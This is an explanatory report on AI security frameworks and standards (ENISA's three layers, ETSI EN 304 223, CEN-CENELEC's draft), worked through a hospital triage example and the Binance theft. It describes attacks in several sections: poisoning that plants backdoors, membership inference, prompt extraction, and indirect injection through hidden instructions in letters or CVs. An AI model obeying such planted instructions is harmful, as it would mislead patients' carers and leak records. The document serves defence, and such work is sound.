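# Layered Security Frameworks and Technical Standards for AI Systems

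## What there is to protect in an AI system, and what a standard is

Layered security frameworks and technical standards for AI set out how organisations should protect AI systems from attack. An AI system here means a deployed product or service that contains one or more AI models, together with its data, software and interfaces. Like any computer system, it runs on servers and networks that intruders can break into. It also has weaknesses of its own because its behaviour comes from data as well as code, so someone can change what it does by altering the data or wording a request cleverly. Layered frameworks sort the defences by where they apply, from the underlying computers to the setting in which people use the system. Technical standards turn such advice into numbered statements that a builder can follow and an outsider can check.

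Five organisations come up again and again:

- ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the publisher of a three-layer framework for AI.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a standards body with a technical committee devoted to securing AI.
- CEN-CENELEC is a pair of European standards organisations whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries, several of them outside the EU.
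- ISO/IEC stands for two worldwide standards organisations that publish much of their work on information technology jointly.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary guidance on computer security.

President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST has renamed projects to match. The new term has the same legal meaning because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "AI" here covers both terms.

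### A hospital and its assets

Suppose a hospital buys a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The hospital fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on several years of its own patient letters so that the output fits clinical shorthand and local practice. It then connects the model to the patient records and uses it in emergency triage. A nurse enters the complaint and vital signs, software fetches the patient's earlier records and any referral letter, and the model proposes how soon a doctor should see the patient.

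In security work, an asset is anything worth protecting. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, requires a complete inventory of assets and the connections between them. The hospital's inventory would start with the training data, both its own patient letters and the vendor's original collection, which the hospital has probably never seen. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, would come next. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and if it has been fine-tuned on the letters, the copy may contain traces of them.

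Other assets exist only because the model is in use. The system prompt is text that the software puts before every request, for instance to set the urgency scale. Retrieved documents are records and letters that the software looks up and adds to a request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Connected tools are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as opening a record or moving a patient up the waiting list. Logs record requests and answers. Investigators need them after an attack, but they are also worth stealing because they are full of patient details.

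Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these assets. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, takes its definitions of these properties from ISO/IEC. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Integrity means accuracy and completeness. Availability means that an authorised user can reach the system and use it on demand. In many businesses a leak is the worst case, but in an emergency department integrity and availability probably matter more. A leaked letter violates a patient's privacy, but a patient can die if the system classifies a heart attack as indigestion or freezes on a crowded night.

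A wrong answer is not always a security failure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, leaves out inaccuracy that no attacker has caused. If a hospital's model misjudges chest pain, the error is a quality problem unless somebody caused it deliberately, in which case it is a breach of integrity. The nurse using the model may see no difference between the two.

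### What an attacker can touch

The most useful question about an attack is what the attacker needs access to. Some attacks require access to the training data or the model itself, others to a single document, and many require only the ability to send requests to the system.

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker could add doctored letters to the fine-tuning set, all pairing a certain odd phrase with low urgency. This can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until the phrase appears. The vendor's data are exposed too. Some large training sets consist of lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

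In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model directly or offers an altered one for others to download or buy. The hospital is exposed because it builds on a model that someone else made. Its own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, since researchers have found backdoors that persisted through later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Evasion changes the input and leaves the training data and the model unchanged. A small alteration, often unnoticeable to people, can make the model produce a wrong output. In a well-known demonstration, researchers got image classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. If the triage system accepted photographs of a rash or an injury, a faint pattern of noise in the picture could change the urgency it proposes.

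Confidentiality attacks draw out information that the system ought to keep, often through ordinary requests:

- In model inversion, an attacker works back from the model's outputs to features of the training data. The result resembles the training examples and is not a copy of them.
- Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, typically by exploiting the fact that a model fits examples from its training better than new ones. Had the hospital fine-tuned on letters from a clinic for one rare disease, a positive result would give away the diagnosis.
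- Model extraction uses many queries to learn about the weights or the structure of a model, or to build an imitation that performs about as well. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models in this way. The knowledge gained also makes other attacks easier to prepare.

A model trained on letters can also leak parts of them verbatim. Language models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker who supplies the opening of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including names and telephone numbers.

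Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input that divert the model from its intended use. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. Someone at the triage terminal might tell the model to drop its urgency scale, or to print its system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment on the second kind of request, in which a few fixed queries extracted over 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

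An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the system by writing instructions into a document that the system will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve it for interview. A referral letter could contain similar text, instructing the model to assign the highest urgency or send a copy of the patient's record to an outside address. The user is often the victim of such an attack, and the nurse would have done nothing wrong.

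The categories overlap, and the documents define them differently. CEN-CENELEC extends data poisoning to the documents a system retrieves while running, whereas ETSI limits the term to training datasets, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss a poisoned document store under indirect prompt injection. A forged letter among the hospital's records could therefore be classed as either data poisoning or indirect prompt injection. The difference hardly matters to the hospital, which has to guard the same store of letters either way, but it matters more to anyone trying to match the requirements of one document to those of another.

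### Why patching and access control fall short

Ordinary computer security remains just as important for AI systems, because an intruder with an administrator's password could read the training data directly instead of using membership inference to work out which records it contains. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis that the French cybersecurity authority issued with agencies from 18 other countries, treats a break-in at the hosting infrastructure as a plausible and critical route into an AI system.

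A patch replaces faulty code with sound code, but a poisoned model may contain no faulty code. The backdoor is in the weights, and scanning tools made for software are not enough to find it. Access control is limited for a different reason: many attackers use channels the hospital has to keep open. A triage system that refused letters from outside doctors would be of little use, and an authorised user can try membership inference with requests that look normal.

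Prompt injection shows the difficulty best, because it resembles a problem that programmers have solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass input to the database in a way that stops it from being treated as a command. David C argues that a language model has no place for such a barrier. The hospital's instructions and the stranger's letter reach the model as one run of text, and the model only predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the letter as data or by training the model to give the hospital's instructions priority. Filtering for known phrases helps much less, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

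Vassilev and colleagues come to a similar conclusion from theory. Cryptographers can prove that certain methods are secure under stated conditions, but the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no such proofs, and some results limit what common defences can achieve. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and they may fail against new attacks. This is reason enough to distrust any product sold as a complete fix, but it does not show that an adequate defence is impossible. A hospital, for example, could accept one that was very good but imperfect.

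A hospital can limit the damage. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a triage model could read an outside letter and propose an urgency rating, but during that step it could not open other patients' records or reorder the waiting list. This restriction is a control, a technical or organisational measure that lowers a security risk. Conventional software around the model enforces it, so it holds even when the injection succeeds. However, it does nothing about a false urgency rating, because a rating is the output the hospital wants from the model. For that, the hospital depends on the nurse's judgement. David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is too high.

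ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. CEN-CENELEC aims for an "appropriate" level of security, reasoning that nobody can eliminate the AI-specific risks. Its draft does not cover conventional IT security, so a hospital that followed it fully would still need other standards for its servers and networks.

### Laws, standards and certificates

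How much effort counts as appropriate, and who can require it, depends on the kind of document. A law binds everyone it covers, and a court or an authority can enforce it. In the United States, "regulation" usually means binding rules that an agency issues under a law, while an EU Regulation, such as the AI Act, is itself a law that applies directly in every member state.

A framework is an organised set of security goals or practices. It is usually voluntary and is not meant to be tested line by line. Guidance is advice on how to do something. It can sound official without being compulsory. For example, Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST document does not have the force of law.

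A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements or guidance for common use. That agreement distinguishes it from a well-written manual. CEN-CENELEC released the draft prEN 18282 for comment in 2026 with a warning on the title page that it "is not a European Standard" and could change without notice. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025, after the full procedure, and set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Organisations may choose whether to follow a standard unless a contract or law requires them to, and EU law gives some standards legal effects.

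In certification, an outside body examines a product, service or organisation and issues a certificate confirming that it meets stated requirements. The certificate can be no better than those requirements, and certificates are hard to compare if every certifier uses its own. ANSSI and its partners therefore asked governments to support evaluation and certification "based on shared standards".

Each numbered statement in a standard is a provision, and its verb shows what kind of provision it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can decline and still conform. "May" gives permission and "can" expresses possibility. ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct citations. CEN-CENELEC follows the convention so strictly that it changed a "may" to "can" when it copied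 the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

Under EN 304 223, the hospital would be both a Developer, because it adapts a model, and a System Operator, because it runs the result. As a System Operator, it "shall" log what the system and its users do, which is a requirement, and "should" analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches, which is a recommendation. A hospital that stored its logs but never read them would meet the requirement without following the recommendation. Similarly, the hospital "shall" analyse the threats to its system, and that analysis "should" cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

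## The three-layer framework, and when layers add protection

ENISA published its three-layer framework in June 2023, two and a half years before ETSI adopted EN 304 223. The AI Act was still a proposal, and the standards it relied on were unlikely to be ready when it took effect. In the meantime, the European Commission asked ENISA to collect existing security practices for AI and find out what national authorities required. Polemi and Praça (2023) did both in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*.

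The framework's main recommendation is that an organisation add AI security to the security work it already does. Layer I is ordinary computer security for the machines and networks that host the AI. Layer II adds practices for the AI components, and Layer III adds whatever a particular economic sector needs. Most of the text is explanation and references to other documents. It has no numbered provisions, so a hospital could use it to plan its work but could not claim conformity with it.

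### Layer I: the host infrastructure

Polemi and Praça divide an organisation's information technology into six building blocks, stacked in a pyramid:

1. Infrastructure: physical assets, such as the hospital's server room.
2. Telecom: networks and network equipment.
3. Applications and technologies: software, including AI systems.
4. Sector services: the digital services an organisation runs, such as a referral portal for outside doctors.
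5. Data and data processes: patient records and the routines that handle them.
6. Users and procedures: staff, outside companies, connected devices and working rules.

The triage model is in one of the six blocks. An attacker who cannot fool the model may still reach it through the network, the records or a member of staff, so the hospital has to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability in every block.

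The basic practice is risk management, which has two phases. In the first, the hospital lists its assets, the threats to each, the weaknesses that could let a threat through and the likely harm, then assigns a risk level to every threat to every asset. In the second, it chooses countermeasures, weighs their cost against the risk they remove, and decides how much risk to accept. Besides attacks, threats include events such as a server misconfiguration or a flood, which can also stop the system. For attacks, Polemi and Praça recommend estimating the likely attacker's means, motive and opportunity. A ransomware gang has the means and a financial motive, and an unpatched server gives it the opportunity. A dismissed employee may have only the motive, unless their old account is still open.

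Layer I also includes certification. The main standard is ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, which sets out principles for evaluating the security of IT products. Its companion, ISO/IEC 18045, gives the minimum steps an evaluator must take. An evaluator could apply both standards to the server that hosts the triage model. Polemi and Praça found no methods for evaluating AI products themselves that could support a certification scheme. They also doubted that a one-off check would be enough, because a fixed list of requirements can quickly go out of date when the product keeps changing.

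Later guidance supports starting with Layer I. In 2025, ANSSI and its partners advised organisations to build AI security on existing good practice in software development, deployment, incident management and the control of suppliers.

### Layer II: the AI components

Polemi and Praça assume in Layer II that the AI system runs on trusted hardware, so this layer depends on Layer I. If an intruder controls the server, carefully cleaning the training data helps little, because the intruder can replace the model trained on it.

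They sort AI assets into six groups: data, models, artefacts such as data policies, people, processes, and tools. People and processes are easy to leave out of an inventory. At the hospital, these would include the clerk who selects letters for fine-tuning and the routine for removing names from the letters.

The framework lists five main threats to machine learning, each with suggested controls.

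| Threat | Suggested controls |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Detect altered inputs; train the model on examples of them; choose models that an attacker cannot easily study through a similar one |
| Poisoning | Assess how exposed the model is; clean the training data; enlarge the training set so that malicious samples have less effect |
| Disclosure of the model or its data | Control access; use federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay where they are |
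| Compromised components, such as an open-source library | Bring machine-learning components under the organisation's usual security policies; evaluate the libraries |
| Failure or malfunction | Reduce bias; test the system for the conditions of use; make its outputs explainable |

The list of five threats omits prompt injection. It draws on a 2021 ENISA study, from before language models were in wide use, and a hospital that relied on it alone would overlook the forged referral letter. The recommended defense against poisoning, a larger training set, dilutes malicious samples, but a hospital that builds one by collecting letters from more outside clinics also gives more strangers a chance to contribute.

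Polemi and Praça count bias, unfairness and a lack of explanation as social threats to an AI system, whereas Vassilev and colleagues leave out errors that no attacker has caused. A security team using the broader definition would have to assess whether the triage model underrates chest pain in women, even if nobody had tampered with it. The hospital needs to know this, but the security team may not be the right people to find out.

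An AI system can change after deployment, so Polemi and Praça want organisations to repeat their risk assessments throughout its life, from the first concept to decommissioning, and to combine them with anomaly detection. Each time the hospital fine-tunes the model on a new year of letters, it has to ask again who could have tampered with them. Testing also becomes harder, because the tester does not always know the right output in advance.

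Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study that gives some evidence of how often attackers use these methods. It covered 139 people who work with machine learning in industry, and most of the attacks they reported had hit ordinary infrastructure. Only 2.1% reported evasion and 1.4% poisoning, which would be about three people and two people. This is only weak support for putting Layer I first, because people cannot report attacks they have not noticed, and attackers design backdoors to go unnoticed. The study also predates most of the systems that now read outside documents and act on them.

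### Layer III: the sector

The third layer covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications. Polemi and Praça picked these sectors because they could find relevant guidance for them, so these may not be the sectors with the greatest risk.

For energy, they point to outdated control systems, remote maintenance and data links between onshore and offshore sites. For cars, they summarise five scenarios from an earlier report by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre:

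- an attacker alters street signs or lane markings so that the car misreads them;
- an attacker poisons the data behind stop sign detection;
- an attacker intercepts and changes messages to the module that plans the route;
- an attacker breaks into a manufacturer's servers and sends rogue software to many cars;
- an attacker jams the sensors or fakes the satellite navigation signal.

Only the sign and poisoning attacks depend on how machine learning works. The other three would also threaten a car with conventional software, so even a sector's own list includes threats that belong to Layer I. The telecommunications part is less detailed and mostly describes what operators use AI for, such as tuning networks and spotting fraud.

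For health, the framework concentrates on connected medical devices. Attackers can get in through the device, its connection to other equipment, or the surrounding applications, and they mainly target old, unpatched devices. Polemi and Praça refer hospitals to EU guidance on medical device security and to ENISA's reports on smart hospitals and on replacing patients' names with codes. This guidance helps with insulin pumps but offers little for a language model that reads letters. ENISA published a closer match at the same time, a case study on medical imaging, which the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* lists alongside one on forecasting electricity demand.

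The sector layer mainly adds knowledge of what happens when a system fails. A phone company whose chatbot freezes for an hour gets complaints, but an emergency department whose triage system freezes for that long needs a paper procedure that the staff have practised.

### The hospital's risks, sorted

| Layer | Risks at the hospital | Who would usually deal with them |
|---|---|---|
| I: host infrastructure | An intruder copies the records or the weights with an administrator's password; ransomware or a power cut stops the servers | IT department, hosting company |
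| II: AI components | Someone doctors the fine-tuning letters; the bought model contains a backdoor; a user tries membership inference; a referral letter carries hidden instructions | Vendor, the team that adapts the model |
| III: sector | Staff have no fallback when the system stops; nurses accept ratings unread on busy nights; a false rating delays treatment | Clinical managers |

The table lists each risk once, at the point where it starts, but real attacks move between layers. Suppose an attacker steals the password of a family doctor's account on the referral portal. That is a failure of conventional security (Layer I), although it happened outside the hospital. The attacker uploads a letter with hidden instructions to assign low urgency, and the model follows them (Layer II). The patient has chest pain, but the waiting room is full and the nurse accepts the rating (Layer III).

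Each group of staff could reasonably believe that it had done its job. The IT department saw a valid login, the model team had tested the model on genuine letters, and the clinical managers had a rule that a nurse confirms every rating. Nobody was responsible for asking whether a letter from a valid account could still be hostile. An organisation that divides security by layer needs someone to follow the whole attack, and the framework leaves the organisation to find that person.

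### What the national authorities had in place

ENISA also sent a questionnaire to the national authorities that deal with cybersecurity or AI. Fourteen of its 30 questions were mandatory. ENISA received ten responses, which Polemi and Praça treat as coming from ten of the EU's 27 member states.

On several points that matter most for enforcement, the authorities reported nothing specific to AI:

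- national auditors or certification bodies to assess the security of AI systems;
- metrics that organisations had to use;
- a duty to carry out dynamic risk assessments, meaning ones that organisations update as the system changes;
- a method for evaluating AI security, such as conformity assessment or certification.

Some other countries were exceptions. One regularly published catalogues of criteria for assessing the security of cloud services, which also covered AI. Two provided guidance on security over the AI life cycle, and one of those documents led to a webinar that reached over 500 people. Another required public bodies and medium-sized and large companies to keep a register of their AI systems and the measures taken to operate them safely. Three said that organisations should report AI incidents through the usual cybersecurity channels, and three had test environments for general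 IT products. One country had no AI-related incidents on record.

Polemi and Praça conclude that the authorities' readiness was low. That is probably right, but the survey is small and early. Seventeen countries are missing, and a blank answer may mean that nobody in the office knew. Some authorities said they were waiting for the AI Act to define their duties, which was sensible in 2023, since few of them yet had a legal task in this field. The results describe a starting point rather than the situation in 2026.

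### Were new standards needed?

At the end of Layer I, Polemi and Praça write that "no new standards or legislative instruments are needed." In their view, targeted guidelines, best practices and tools for evaluating AI were missing.

As a prediction, this failed quickly. An annex to the same document lists several ISO/IEC standards for AI then in development, including one on risk management and one on management systems. Four months later, Polemi (2023), in *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)*, told a security conference that CEN-CENELEC was preparing a European standard on AI risk management. The AI Act has since become law, and ETSI has adopted EN 304 223. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, ETSI did so because conventional defences alone do not suffice against data poisoning and indirect prompt injection,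 which call for tailored ones. CEN-CENELEC then released its own draft, prEN 18282.

The framework itself gives better evidence that new standards were needed than the fact that committees wrote them. Polemi and Praça report that certification schemes for AI had no evaluation methods and that the authorities had no metrics. Guidelines could have helped a hospital protect itself, but a certifier needs requirements precise enough that a product can fail them, and writing those is the job of a standards body.

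Polemi and Praça seem to have meant the sentence to cover more than servers and networks, because the surrounding list is about AI risk assessment, AI attackers and the evaluation of AI products. A more generous reading is that the sentence refers only to conventional security, since it ends the description of that layer. Read that way, it was largely correct, since even prEN 18282 leaves conventional security to other standards.

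### When layers help

ENISA's layers divide up the work of securing an AI system. This differs from defence in depth, a common justification for layers, which puts several barriers in the path of the same attack so that if one fails, the next will stop it. For example, an intruder who copies the patient records with an administrator's stolen password gets past the controls in Layer I and never meets those in Layer II.

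Suppose there are three separate routes into the hospital's system, one for each layer, and an attacker tries them all. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Neglecting one layer leaves its route open even if the other two are well secured.

Now suppose that the attacker has only one route and that three barriers stand across it. For the forged letter, barrier A could be a filter that looks for hidden instructions, barrier B the model's training to treat letters as data, and barrier C the nurse who checks the rating. The attack succeeds only if all three fail:

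P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

This formula always holds. If the failures are independent, the conditions don't change the probabilities. Three barriers that each fail against 10% of attacks would then let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or one attack in a thousand.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a fifth of each barrier's failures are shared, so that the same 2% of attacks defeat all three. Each barrier's remaining failures, on 8% of attacks, are independent, and all three coincide on only 0.08³, or about 0.05%, of attacks. In total, just over 2% of attacks succeed, twenty times as many as before. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time when tested alone, so separate tests would not reveal the problem. It appears in the conditional probabilities. The model's training fails on about 26% of the attacks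 that get past the filter, and the nurse misses about 78% of those that get past both.

A fourth barrier with the same shared weakness would hardly help, since 0.02 + 0.08⁴ is still about 2%. Halving the shared failures would cut the total to 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%, even if each barrier still failed 10% of the time. A hospital with money for one more measure should therefore ask what could defeat its existing barriers together before buying another barrier.

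Several weaknesses could cause the triage system's barriers to fail together. If the filter and the triage model are built on the same language model, the same wording may fool both. A nurse who sees the model's rating before forming a view may be drawn towards it, so that the third barrier partly repeats the second. The hospital could ask the nurse to enter a rating before seeing the model's. A single administrator's account may also be able to switch off the filter, rewrite the system prompt and delete the logs. Research on layered safeguards for AI models has found that their failures can be correlated, so a stack of them protects less than their separate failure rates suggest.

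The calculation is more limited in security than in fields such as bridge design because its probabilities are averages over some collection of attacks, and attackers choose which attacks to use. Someone who finds a hidden instruction that gets past all three barriers will put it in every letter, pushing the success rate far above 2% until somebody notices. The figures are therefore useful for comparing arrangements of barriers, but not for forecasting how many attacks will succeed.

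### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. They were after money rather than an AI system, but they had to get past a series of barriers, and one of Binance's own AI tools helped them do it.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) retells Binance's report on the attack, which began in June. An engineer who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

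In September, the attackers approached a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site, posing as a company that was hiring. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the interviews included a video call with a supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. Setting it up ran malicious code, which replaced part of a legitimate development tool and evaded the computer's security software.

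On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two more employees. One was the engineer they had first infected in June, whose new computer held a token for deploying containers (packaged programs that run on a server). The other was a wallet developer. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the developer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

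Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported the next day that the company had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. If that is right, the protection around the keys may have worked as designed. The attackers did not need to steal the keys, because they could get the signing service to use them.

Most of the failures belong to ENISA's Layer I. Employees could run unvetted software on work computers, the security software missed the malware, and a token on one laptop gave the attackers a way into the wallet service. Muncaster quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who wants tighter control over what staff can download and run but concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

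The sector's own safeguards, which would fall under Layer III, also failed. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. An exchange could limit the speed or size of withdrawals, or require a second person to approve large ones from a separate device, but whatever limits Binance had did not stop the thieves in time. Constantin reports that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November.

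Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The rest was a poisoned installation tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. In this view, companies have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI but have rarely asked what attackers could do with the AI tools that companies use.

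The list of steps fits Binance's account and is a good argument against treating the theft as proof that ordinary security is obsolete. It shows only that the attackers could have managed without AI, not that they did. It is also unclear whether the tool's failure was specific to AI, because Muncaster does not explain whether the attackers tricked a model or simply used the access the tool already had. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that access was at least part of the problem. It is dangerous to let any one employee access an AI tool that can reach many employees' computers. If access was part of the problem, the remedy is an old one, much like the limit on privileges that David C recommends against prompt injection.

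The theft also shows how barriers can fail together. The barriers included security software, login credentials, the AI tool's access rules, deployment permissions and the signing service. Most of them seem to have relied on the same assumption, that a request from an engineer's computer came from the engineer. Once the attackers controlled the right computers, the later barriers were much more likely to fail. Even after one barrier worked in June, the attackers' odds were better than at the start because they kept what they had learned about the staff. Binance says it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. The FBI also attributes this theft to a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it. Those 57 cases are weak evidence of how the barriers would perform against an attacker who was already inside.

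Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would have kept the fake assignment off the work computer whether or not the engineer suspected anything. Segal adds that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the file means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance. Employers can address the problem at little expense by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The same promise would suit a hospital, where nurses may be embarrassed to admit they accepted a strange rating without reading the letter.

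## The European baseline for AI security, EN 304 223

Unlike ENISA's framework, EN 304 223 is a standard that organisations can conform to. It has 72 numbered provisions for anyone who builds, adapts or runs an AI system. ETSI calls them a baseline, meaning a minimum for every deployed AI system. Most of the wording comes from a British government code, whose history largely explains why some parts of the standard are strict and others are vague.

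### From guidelines to a European standard

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. They give recommendations for four stages, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) lists as design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The NCSC aimed them mainly at providers whose products use a hosted model or access one through an outside company's interface.

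In May 2024 the British government published a draft code of practice based on the guidelines and asked for comments. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported its plan to issue a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) goes through the resulting edits, many of which explain wording that is now in EN 304 223:

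- The government replaced "data controller" with "data custodian", because the first term already has a meaning in data protection law.
- It removed fixed time limits from the provisions on staff training so that they would not be too prescriptive.
- It cut detailed instructions on testing. Some respondents had found them too prescriptive, and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
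- It turned the restoring of a "known good state" after an attack from a requirement into a recommendation, and made guidance for users a requirement.
- It added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models.

The UK government announced that it had changed continuous monitoring of infrastructure from a "should" to a "shall". Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it published alongside the response, still uses "should", so the edit seems to have been missed. ETSI copied that wording, so an organisation can conform to the European standard without monitoring its infrastructure continuously.

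ETSI (2025) issued almost the same text in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI added notes on how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act and dropped a British table of examples showing which companies hold which role. It also listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the specification, including material from Google, Cisco and Nvidia and a trial version of OpenAI's safety framework. On a strict reading, a hospital applying the specification would have needed all 21. ETSI lists the same documents as optional reading in the European standard.

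That September, ETSI sent the draft European standard out for a combined public enquiry and vote. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes feedback from industry, governments and academia through the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries. The 72 provisions kept their April wording. ETSI also kept two cross-references it had added to the British text, but they appear to be swapped. One directs readers who want to secure their data to the principle on supply chains, and the other directs readers interested in open-source models to the principle on infrastructure.

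The main change between April and December was therefore that the text became a European standard, which displaces conflicting national ones. ETSI says this status brings alignment with the AI Act, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that EN 304 223 has no direct connection to the Act's programme of harmonised standards, which includes the overlapping draft prEN 18282.

### Phases, principles and roles

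ETSI groups 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life and numbers each provision by its position. For example, 5.1.2-6 is the sixth provision under the second principle of the first phase, and the leading 5 is the chapter number. An extra decimal, as in 5.2.4-2.1, marks a sub-provision. The table counts a provision under "shall" if it contains any requirement.

| Phase | Principle | Main content | "Shall" | Only "should" |
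|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness | Train staff in AI security according to their jobs | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Secure design | Assess risks before building; vet outside components; limit permissions | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Analyse threats; apply controls; pass on threats that remain | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Let people oversee the system and judge its outputs | 1 | 4 |
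| Development | 5. Assets | Keep an inventory; protect data and weights; plan recovery from attacks on AI | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Control access; separate development from live use; plan for incidents | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | Justify the use of poorly documented models; re-test released ones | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Record the design, data sources and changes to prompts | 3 | 3 |
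| Development | 9. Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Users | Explain how the system uses people's data and where it can fail | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Supply patches, and plan for cases where no patch is possible | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Log activity; watch for changes in behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Securely delete data and models on transfer or retirement | 2 | 0 |

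EN 304 223 has 49 provisions that contain a requirement and 23 that contain only recommendations. The recommendations are concentrated in the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring, where only four of 15 provisions contain a "shall", compared with almost four in five across the other ten principles. ETSI is much stricter about preparation and record-keeping than about examining what the system does.

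The standard names five stakeholder groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. These three have nearly all the duties. End-users, such as the nurse, must protect sensitive data but otherwise mostly receive information.

The fifth group, Affected Entities, is oddly defined as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A model's triage rating directly affects a patient in the emergency department, but the patient does not use the model and so belongs to none of the five groups. The British government created this group after respondents complained that "end-user" left out people whom AI affects in other ways, so the drafters probably meant to include such patients. Under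 the literal definition, though, the recommendation to support End-users and Affected Entities during a security incident does not cover them.

### The hospital's duties

If the hospital had used the vendor's language model unmodified, the hospital would be the System Operator and the vendor would be the Developer. The hospital would also be the Data Custodian for the patient records that the triage system retrieves, because the definition covers any data the system needs to function. The hospital fine-tuned the model, so it is also a Developer.

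| Role | Who holds it after fine-tuning | Requirements include |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor for the original model; the hospital for the adapted one | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts; separate development from live use; test before release; provide security updates where possible |
| System Operator | The hospital | Test before deployment; log activity; adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI; tell nurses about limitations and planned updates |
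| Data Custodian | The hospital for its letters and records; whoever controls the vendor's original training data | Make sure the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data; keep an inventory; check and clean the data |

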